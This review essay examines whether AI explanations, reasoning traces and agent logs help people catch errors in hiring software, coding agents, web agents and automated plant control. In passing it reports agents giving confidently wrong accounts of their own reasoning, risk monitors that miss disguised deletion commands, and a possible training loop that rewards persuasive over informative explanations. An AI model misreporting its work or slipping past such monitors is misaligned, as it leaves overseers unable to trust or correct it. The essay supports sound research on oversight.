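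In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but about the same share of wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who read arguments for and against. They were also readier to accept answers in general, with a threshold of about −0.4, compared with about −0.2 for each of those two groups. The trace seems to have made people both better at judging answers and readier to accept them, and for wrong answers the two effects cancelled out. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results don't support that conclusion for traces, but it describes one-sided justifications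 fairly well, since people who read one accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, yet Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the high rate to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. False trust also falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, as happened with the trace. The measure matters to a student who will act on every answer she accepts, but someone whose job is to catch errors should care more about the share of wrong answers rejected, which the trace did not change.

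All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The percentages imply that people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. With the best explanation in the experiment, which gave arguments for and against, they accepted 45 of 96, or seven fewer. If every judgement were independent, a 95% confidence interval for this effect would run from about 7 percentage points worse than the answer alone to 21 points better. The true interval is probably wider because each person made several judgements. The main text reports no significance tests.

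The experiment also used people who couldn't verify the answers, so that they would have to depend on the explanations. According to Fok and Weld's theory, explanations should be of little help to such readers, and accuracy rose from 54% to at most 60%. The hiring manager is better off because she has the file to check against.

### Arguments against an answer

Palod and colleagues compare giving arguments for and against an answer with peer review at scientific conferences, where reviewers list a submission's strengths and weaknesses and a more senior reviewer weighs them. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar with highlighted words, but accuracy didn't significantly improve.

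The weakness of the idea is that a model can object to a right answer just as it can justify a wrong one. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly. The model that wrote the objections warned that someone might mistake an even function for an odd one or forget a factor of one half, though the solution contained neither mistake. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell such hypothetical objections from real ones, so objections help her only if those against wrong answers tend to be more convincing than those against right ones.

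The results varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. Among those who said they might solve it given more time, 64% of judgements were correct with arguments for and against, compared with 47% for the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 57% and 47%, but the plain trace did slightly better, at 59%. People who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80% of the time when they saw only the model's answer, but 62% of the time with arguments for and against. These subgroups are small and based on self-ratings. The pattern is still plausible, because people with partial knowledge can test an objection, which can only add doubt for those who already know the answer.

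The value of objections also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the rates in the table stayed the same. Readers of arguments for and against would catch about 11 of the wrong answers, and readers of the plain trace about 9. But readers of arguments for and against would also reject about 317 right answers, compared with 245 for readers of the trace. They would catch one or two more errors but wrongly override about 70 more right answers.

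A good objection is one the hiring manager can settle. If it reads "The certificate on page 3 may meet the requirement under its older name," she can open that page and decide whether the certificate qualifies. "The assessment may have overlooked relevant experience" would give her no information about this particular rejection, because it could accompany any rejection.

### Missing steps and confident wording

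A careful reader may be able to find a flaw in a model's written reasoning without knowing the right answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of planted flaws people notice. Each of 800 people recruited online read one item, which consisted of an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some items, the researchers had removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

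| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A missing step may be harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail, because it isn't in the text and readers may fill it in themselves without realizing it. Park and colleagues suggest that some people considered the omitted steps too obvious to mention. In hiring, for example, the software might write that an applicant has four years of experience and therefore doesn't qualify, without giving the number of years the post requires. A manager who assumes that the requirement must be five years has supplied the missing step herself.

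People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read reasoning without one. People who reported an error trusted it much less, at 2.0 compared with 3.1 on a seven-point scale. Trust therefore depended partly on whether people had noticed the flaw, although those who distrusted the system from the start may also have been more inclined to report one.

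The researchers also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common of the three flaws. It is unclear how common they are, because the researchers report missing steps in more than half of the texts, but in a separate check with one of the same models, only about a quarter contained any of the three flaws.

The wording of the reasoning also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues worded it cautiously (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutrally, or confidently (with phrases such as "without doubt"). Of the people who read cautious wording, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident wording. These averages appear to include reasoning without planted flaws, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling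 flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Confident wording had no detectable effect on people's agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system, so a company that surveyed its users only about trust wouldn't notice any harm.

The verdict affected whether people reported an error more than the wording did. When the reasoning had no planted flaw, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the label the test's creators assigned, and 27% if it didn't. When the planted flaw was a contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%. This is partly sensible, because readers who disagree with a conclusion have grounds to suspect the argument for it. But people also overlook more flaws when they agree with the conclusion. A manager who already doubts an applicant may read a faulty reason for rejecting him less critically than she should.

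Moral verdicts are an unusual test, since people can reasonably disagree about them. The planted flaws were also isolated edits to otherwise sound reasoning, while a model's own mistakes can be subtler or come several at a time.

### Formats that readers prefer

Readers are poor judges of which explanations help them. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, which another model wrote afterwards, but only 57% of the traces.

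Based on counts calculated from the paper's percentages, people had rejected only 8 of 51 wrong answers when they rated the trace as helpful, compared with 38 of 49 when they rated it as unhelpful. They had also rejected more right answers when they rated the trace as unhelpful (18 of 38, compared with 7 of 62). People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Others may have taken a confusing trace as a warning, in which case a summary that removes the confusion could also remove useful evidence.

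*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format designed to make solutions easier to check. The format divides a solution into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and partial result. Readers can click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model rewrites the rest. In the experiment, 80 people checked solutions to four mathematical word problems, two of which the model had got wrong. About half saw the new format, and the others saw an ordinary reasoning trace.

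| | New format (37 people) | Ordinary trace (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly more useful and easier to use, but they performed worse with it on every measure. The differences in judgement and correction weren't statistically significant. Nearly two thirds of those with the new format missed both wrong solutions, compared with fewer than half of those with the ordinary trace. Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the benefits, because the self-contained steps made the solutions about three times as long. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and structure, so a shorter version might do better.

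Lim and colleagues also found that preference and performance diverged, though less clearly than they suggest in their summary. They recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. To test error detection, they showed each person one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error. When asked which format was the most helpful overall, the most people (13) chose the one that set out a plan and then carried it out, while 11 chose plain step-by-step reasoning and another 11 chose a series of smaller questions.

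People noticed 92% to 96% of the planted errors in every format, but they were better at locating them in some formats than in others. When people pointed to a step, they chose the right one in 21 of 22 cases with plain reasoning and 12 of 21 with the plan format. They also wrongly flagged 2 of 26 sound texts with plain reasoning and 5 of 26 with the plan format, though that difference could easily be chance.

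The study's design probably contributed to the high detection rates. Readers could compare six versions of the same solution, which made a version that disagreed with the others stand out. The researchers also counted the response "I cannot determine" as noticing an error. The difference in locating errors is large, but the plain and plan formats each had only six texts with planted errors, so one or two errors that were hard to locate could account for much of it.

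In a separate test, Lim and colleagues asked people whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision. On a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no), the average was 1.8 when the model answered directly and between 2.3 and 2.6 for the formats that set out more reasoning. Most people still leaned towards verifying, and these are stated intentions. But if people act on them, visible reasoning could lower the inspection rate as well as affect how well people judge what they inspect.

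### What helps a reader who is paying attention

An attentive hiring manager would first look in the file, but the experiments mostly kept participants from checking outside evidence in this way. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't check, and Schröppel excluded people who repeatedly copied text from the problems or solutions, to stop them from using other tools. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people judge a text by itself than of how well they use it to find evidence elsewhere.

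Explanations that point to such evidence look more promising. Palod and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and others with general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. These results agree with Fok and Weld's theory.

People who often read traces want this kind of help. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who complained of long, repetitive traces and of being unable to connect conclusions to premises. Some already looked up claims on the web. The researchers built a system that searches the web for evidence about factual claims, uses a logic program to test whether steps follow from their premises, and marks suspicious steps for the reader to inspect. The 16 people they interviewed found it helpful.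 But Schröppel's participants liked their format too, so the system still needs a test of how many errors people find with it.

The weakness with missing steps suggests a simple change to the wording of reasons. The software could always state the requirement beside what it found in the file ("five years required, four found"). A missing requirement would then leave a visible gap, and the manager could compare both numbers with their sources. Neutral or cautious wording is also a sensible default because confident phrases add no evidence, but it may increase false alarms as well as the number of errors readers catch.

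Readers might also do better if they knew which flaws to look for. When Park and colleagues asked an AI model whether reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79% without raising more false alarms. When they told it to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the texts that had none. The researchers asked their human participants only whether the reasoning contained an error, so they may have underestimated how many flaws people could find if they had a short list of flaws beside the text.

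## Explanations in the supervision of automated systems and AI agents

A power plant, a group of drones or an AI agent, unlike a job application, keeps changing while someone supervises it, and a failure can begin at any time. The supervisor needs to know what the system is doing now and what it will do next, as well as why it made a particular decision.

Human factors researchers use the term automation transparency for displays that provide this information. (Engineers also call automation transparent when users don't notice it, which is nearly the opposite.) *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a prominent model with three levels. The first level shows the system's goals and proposed actions. The second adds the system's reasoning, and the third adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Someone supervising drones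 might see that the system plans to send drone 4 to the north gate, that it chose drone 4 because it is the closest, and that the drone will probably arrive in six minutes. Explanations of predictions and answers mostly belong to the second level.

### Does transparency help supervisors?

For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir screened more than 1,500 papers and found 17 that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. About half concerned military tasks. Nine measured situation awareness and found that greater transparency either improved it or made no difference. Only two studies found that the extra information increased mental workload.

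The results were encouraging when the system proposed a plan and the supervisor had to accept or reject it. In some of these experiments, people with more information accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result for managing uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. With greater transparency, people were better at telling right advice from wrong, made correct decisions faster and found the work less demanding. Showing them how confident the system was did not make them more accurate.

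These results are much better than the near-zero average in Haag's meta-analysis of explained predictions, probably because the displays often contained the facts people needed to check a plan. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, participants had to check whether a proposed drone mission broke any of the constraints they had received beforehand. If a drone may fly for at most 40 minutes and the display shows a planned flight time of 55, the supervisor can reject the plan without understanding how the system made it. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can use them to verify the result. But some experiments with proposals found no benefit from transparency, and in at least one, people used the advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it.

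In six of the 17 papers, people only monitored the system, which is the arrangement closest to being out of the loop. Van de Merwe and colleagues leave this arrangement out of their conclusion that transparency is promising. In one of these experiments, people followed an autonomous member of a military squad by video while looking out for threats. More information about the squad member made little difference to how accurately they detected targets around it. This is a weak test, since knowing a robot's plans doesn't necessarily help anyone spot a threat. Still, the clearest benefits came in tasks that already required people to make a decision, so we can't conclude from them that transparency would keep a passive supervisor alert.

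A further difficulty is that results can depend on how researchers measure situation awareness. In one experiment, a more transparent display improved people's scores on a test of their knowledge of the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Most of the experiments also used students or other people with no experience of the job, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

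Some evidence comes from professionals. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on the same line of research, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but not on workload. On a real ship, the navigator must also decide to look at the display, so interpreting it correctly is only part of supervision.

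### When following the advice is the improvement

A transparent display can improve results simply by persuading people to follow good advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this in a simulation of two ships about to collide. An aid recommended turning left or right and was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that required a turn. In an earlier experiment, people followed such an aid only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They often preferred to turn right and pass behind the other ship, as the rules of navigation require, even when the aid recommended turning left.

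In the new experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that the aid took the navigation rules into account. The students followed its advice more often and performed better than people in the earlier experiment. But the earlier aid hadn't considered the rules, so the students may have followed the new one more often because its advice was closer to what they would have done anyway. In a second experiment, half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was, but seeing this brought no benefit.

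The students rejected too much good advice, so an explanation that made them more compliant helped. The hiring manager has the opposite problem. She already accepts nearly everything, so she would miss more errors if she became more compliant. The same caution applies to a meta-analysis by Sargent and others, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise. It covered both normal operation and failures, and found that transparency greatly improved the combined accuracy of people and automation. But transparency also made people depend more on the automation, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that they caught more of its mistakes.

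### Nuclear operators and a plant that starts itself

Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe, come closer to the supervision of an AI agent. The participants were licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two experiments, they ran the plant with automation that controlled individual components. When more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside each component, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and found the work less complex.

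In the first experiment, operators heard spoken messages identifying the equipment that had failed, but not why, and their ratings of their own situation awareness didn't improve. In the second, the messages included the reason for the failure, and the ratings rose. The reasons may have made the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and self-ratings may not match operators' actual awareness.

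In the third experiment, an automatic system started up the whole plant from cold while operators monitored it and intervened if it had problems. Some operators had two additional displays showing the current step, any alerts, and the system's past and upcoming actions. The others had to work out the state of the plant from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or task success. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations and verified information about the plant less often.

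This is only one experiment, and the review doesn't explain the result. The operators may have watched the description of the automation instead of the plant, or the orderly list of completed steps may have reassured them. Either way, a display meant to support supervision seems to have reduced checking. The same could happen in hiring if the software showed a row of completed steps, such as "diploma read" and "experience compared", and the manager looked at the row instead of opening the file.

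### What reviewers missed in an agent's log

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites, running code and filling in forms. Most agents show a log of these steps, often with the model's reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors with such logs. The tests used Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that operates a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

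In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over its work. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save money. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price for a child in the aquarium task and estimated it. Three of them noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

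Anyone who read only the log would miss some errors. In the failed pizza order, according to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it hadn't scrolled down to a section of appetizers whose heading was already on the screen. A log of completed steps has no entry for a section the agent never read. Park and colleagues found that readers of written reasoning have similar trouble with missing steps, but here the missing material was on a website the reader might never have seen.

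Participants also found the logs long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, and some went back to the log only when the result seemed odd. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and thought this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the log. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants judged finished results and always had access to the full log.

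| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The counts were calculated from the percentages in the paper. People recognised the fewest wrong results with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong result, they often wrote that the steps seemed reasonable or resembled what they would have done themselves. An agent can make a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan, so an accurate summary of the plan can still hide the error. However, the differences between the summaries are uncertain because each summary was used with different tasks, some of which may have been harder.

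### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant place in the log and highlighted the evidence on a picture of the website. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the results were wrong.

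Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log. The paper's averages for each kind of answer are enough to calculate how many errors people found.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

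The small difference in accuracy came entirely from cases where the result was correct. People recognised the same number of errors with both displays, but with the new one they recognised them faster and were more confident about the errors they missed. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could have failed to detect a fairly large effect on accuracy in either direction. The faster recognition could also be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only just distinguishable from no effect.

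The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers annotated the requirements by hand, ticking each one if the agent's log listed it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Checking a sum doesn't reveal whether the prices in it are right. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

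The participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, because someone who looks up the price of a museum ticket doesn't depend on the log. In ordinary work, a display that takes people to the right page saves time for those who would have redone the task anyway. It might also get others to check more, but this experiment couldn't test that because it asked everyone for a verdict on every result.

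### Silent errors in working code

Programmers who use AI agents can also look for errors by running and testing the code. But a test reveals an error only if it covers the case in which the code fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that the available tests don't catch. Thirty-six participants with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent error and passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

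Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They seldom failed because they did nothing.

| What participants did about silent errors | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested or examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
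| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without going through all of these stages. The largest drop was from checking anything to checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions wouldn't reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of this test, the programmer had to ask what could be wrong with refunds in particular.

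Nearly all of these cases would be recorded as inspected in a log of clicks. People made some additional check in at least 92% of them, but checked for a risk specific to the task in only 56%. In five of the 35 cases in which people had the decisive evidence in front of them, they overlooked its meaning, as did some operators of the simulated space capsule who had opened all the necessary readings.

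Participants were usually confident even when they missed an error. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 failed cases with a rating. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but part of that time went into fixing the error, so the difference doesn't reflect careful checking alone. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed.

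A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a single task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Overall, a visible failure at any earlier point made no difference to whether participants fixed silent errors. If attention does fade after one success, an occasional obvious mistake can't keep a supervisor alert through the hundreds of correct results that a good agent produces.

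Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after learning how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed a relevant risk and they interpreted the evidence better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice with the tasks and the interface may also have contributed to the improvement.

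The experiment did not compare explanations with no explanations. Participants could ask the agent questions about its code, and some asked it to check its own work or write tests, but the researchers didn't vary what the agent told them. The results show how often people miss silent errors when they can question the agent, but not how many they would have missed without its answers, or whether a better account of the code would have helped. The agent's first attempt was also wrong unusually often, in four tasks out of six, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

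### How experienced developers review agents

Developers at work decide for themselves what to check, unlike the participants in most experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents daily. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

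They did much of their supervision before the agent began. They wrote permanent instructions, listed files the agent must not delete, made a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones they could test separately. They reviewed its work after it had finished. Few watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning mid-task unless prompted. The researchers think this was partly because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly. A developer who gives an agent a whole day's work may not be able to leave it unwatched.

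Developers often took shortcuts in their review. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed explanations and summaries of changes for anything that looked wrong, and they trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed.

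The experiments suggest why these shortcuts can fail. In the study of Magentic-UI, participants often justified accepting wrong results on the grounds that the plan was reasonable. In the programming experiment, every silent error had passed the automatic checks. Two agents can agree because they make the same mistake. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is especially risky because developers then check least where they would find it hardest to recognise an error.

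But the shortcuts aren't necessarily careless. Developers find it harder to read code they didn't write, agents write a lot of it, and developers may have to review everything again when the agent fixes a single mistake. They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as good enough rather than perfect supervision. The interviews can't establish whether it was good enough, because nobody counted the errors the developers missed.

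These developers often read the agent's explanation instead of the code. How well this works depends on how accurately the explanation describes the code. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said that it sounded very confident when it was wrong.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command, making a payment or changing a file. These requests can come a minute apart, and users may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

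A user can be out of the loop even when an agent needs her permission to continue, because clicking "yes" is the easiest answer and nearly all of the actions are harmless. The hiring department's approver has the same problem with his batches of fifty, but an agent's requests also interrupt whatever else the user is doing. Adding an explanation to each request gives her better grounds for a decision but also more to read. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, she would spend over half an hour a day reading them.

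*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable supervision requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and they argue that people gradually lose all three with long-term AI use because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and do the work themselves.

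They answer the objection that this is only a problem of tools by arguing that better explanations, fuller reasoning traces and more detailed logs are necessary but not enough. Understanding explanations takes the same mental abilities that using AI weakens. Users rarely study explanations in detail, and explanations can be wrong, fix people's attention on the agent's answer and increase trust that the agent doesn't deserve. A better display also can't stop an employer from making people approve actions for hours on end or supervise work they don't understand, which requires changes in how the organisation works.

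Mitchell and colleagues go further than Zhang and colleagues, who doubt that explanations are enough for someone already out of the loop. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, an explanation that works well when a company introduces an agent could become less useful every month, even if neither the agent nor the explanation changes.

The evidence for such a decline is much weaker than the evidence that people miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of skill and critical thinking, developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and feeling disengaged doesn't prove that someone catches fewer errors. They also cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which describe shortcuts at a single point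 in time and so can't show that developers check less well than they did a year earlier. The two papers aren't independent, since Passi is an author of both.

Two results in *Looks Fine to Me* cast doubt on the claim that supervising agents always makes people worse at it, whatever feedback they get. Participants who frequently delegated tasks to agents were no worse at fixing silent errors than those who seldom did, and participants got better at fixing them during the session, after receiving feedback. Neither result refutes the claim, because a study with 36 participants could easily miss a moderate difference between frequent and infrequent users, and a session of six tasks can't show what happens over months.

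The slogan also combines fatigue, which an experiment could establish within a day, with loss of skill, which would require a much longer study.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user is supposed to authorise along the way. This distinction is fair, but it is a reason to expect slower adaptation, not evidence that people won't adapt.

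The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which developers use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training would reward smooth plans and confident summaries, and explanations would become more persuasive without becoming more informative. The paper doesn't report that this has happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a rising approval rate as proof that an agent's explanations are improving.

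### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines months of use, rare errors and a comparison between people with and without explanations, the three conditions that matter most to the hiring manager. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiment spent about 45 minutes with an aid that was wrong in one case out of eight. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared two displays in hour-long sessions, but half of the results were wrong and both displays included the agent's log. Dissanayake and colleagues followed people over repeated tasks but did not compare explanations, and their agent was wrong more often than right. The developers in the interviews had used agents at work for some time, but nobody measured how many errors they caught.

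Such an experiment would be difficult but not impossible, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that reviewers catch half of all errors without explanations and 60% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 385 wrong results in each group, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. If 1% of results are wrong, each group would have to review 38,500 results. Twenty reviewers who each receive 40 results a day would need about ten weeks. If only 0.1% are wrong, they would need about two years.

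The researchers would have to count errors in unopened files as missed and record which files each reviewer opened. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether explanations had changed how often reviewers open files or how well they judge what they see. They would also need a second team to assess the same applications independently, since the company's own records contain only the errors someone has found. The first few days would probably resemble existing experiments. The later weeks would be more informative, because by then each reviewer would typically have seen a hundred correct results since the last wrong one.

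## Getting supervisors to look at the right moment

A reviewer who sees a hundred correct results between two wrong ones could do much better if she knew where to look. Her employer could keep her in the role of supervisor and help her by flagging doubtful results, limiting how many cases she receives, making her pause before accepting a result, planting errors for her to find, or training her on the software's mistakes.

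### Flags and the errors they miss

The simplest flag is an explanation that appears only when the software has low confidence in its result. The manager has less to read, and she knows to look when an explanation appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software has 99% confidence in each of 9,000 results and 80% in each of another 1,000, and that both percentages are accurate. It will get about 90 results wrong in the first group and 200 in the second. If she opens only the 1,000 flagged results, she reads a tenth of the applications and sees about 69% of the errors.

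The other 90 errors go out unread, even though the software's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Overconfident software would let more errors through, and if it misread every Portuguese diploma with 99% confidence, it would flag none of those errors. The manager can estimate how many errors the flags miss by checking a random sample of unflagged results, but a sample of 300 would contain only about three errors, so most would remain uncorrected.

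Lowering the threshold for a flag doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an independent researcher used fixed rules and a language model to score 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, from 0 to 100. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised deletion commands. To stop every dangerous action, the system also had to stop nearly every safe one, because some dangerous actions scored as low as harmless ones.

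A second AI system could look for errors that the first doesn't flag. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many more of them combining the systems would produce. Omissions also occur in practice. Naito cites research on clinical summaries by language models that found omissions in 3.45% of cases and invented content in 1.47%.

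Even a flag that appears in the right place may not change what people do. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, but only when it was low. They did no better than people who saw the same explanation without the confidence information.

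### Explanations for resuming a task

After an alert, a supervisor has to work out what is going on. The hiring manager can reread the file, but the driver of an automated car may have only seconds. In a 2022 experiment, Avetisyan and colleagues showed 340 licensed drivers six short videos of an automated car behaving unexpectedly. In one video, the car stopped abruptly, and a pedestrian crossed the street some seconds later.

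One group saw no explanation. The others all saw what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"). Some of them also saw what this meant (the pedestrian intended to cross), and some of those also saw what might happen next ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). In half of the explanation conditions, a synthetic voice also read the message aloud. The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing each video to ask questions, as Kaber and Endsley had done.

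All three kinds of explanation raised situation awareness, and the voice raised it slightly further. Adding detail did not significantly change awareness, but explanations that covered the meaning of the situation without a prediction produced the most trust. They also took more mental effort than no explanation.

Participants in this experiment watched clips of 30 to 45 seconds with no other task, so none of them were out of the loop. They also never took over the car. Some of the improvement may have come from messages that revealed the answers, since a message about a pedestrian helps participants answer a question about who is in front of the car.

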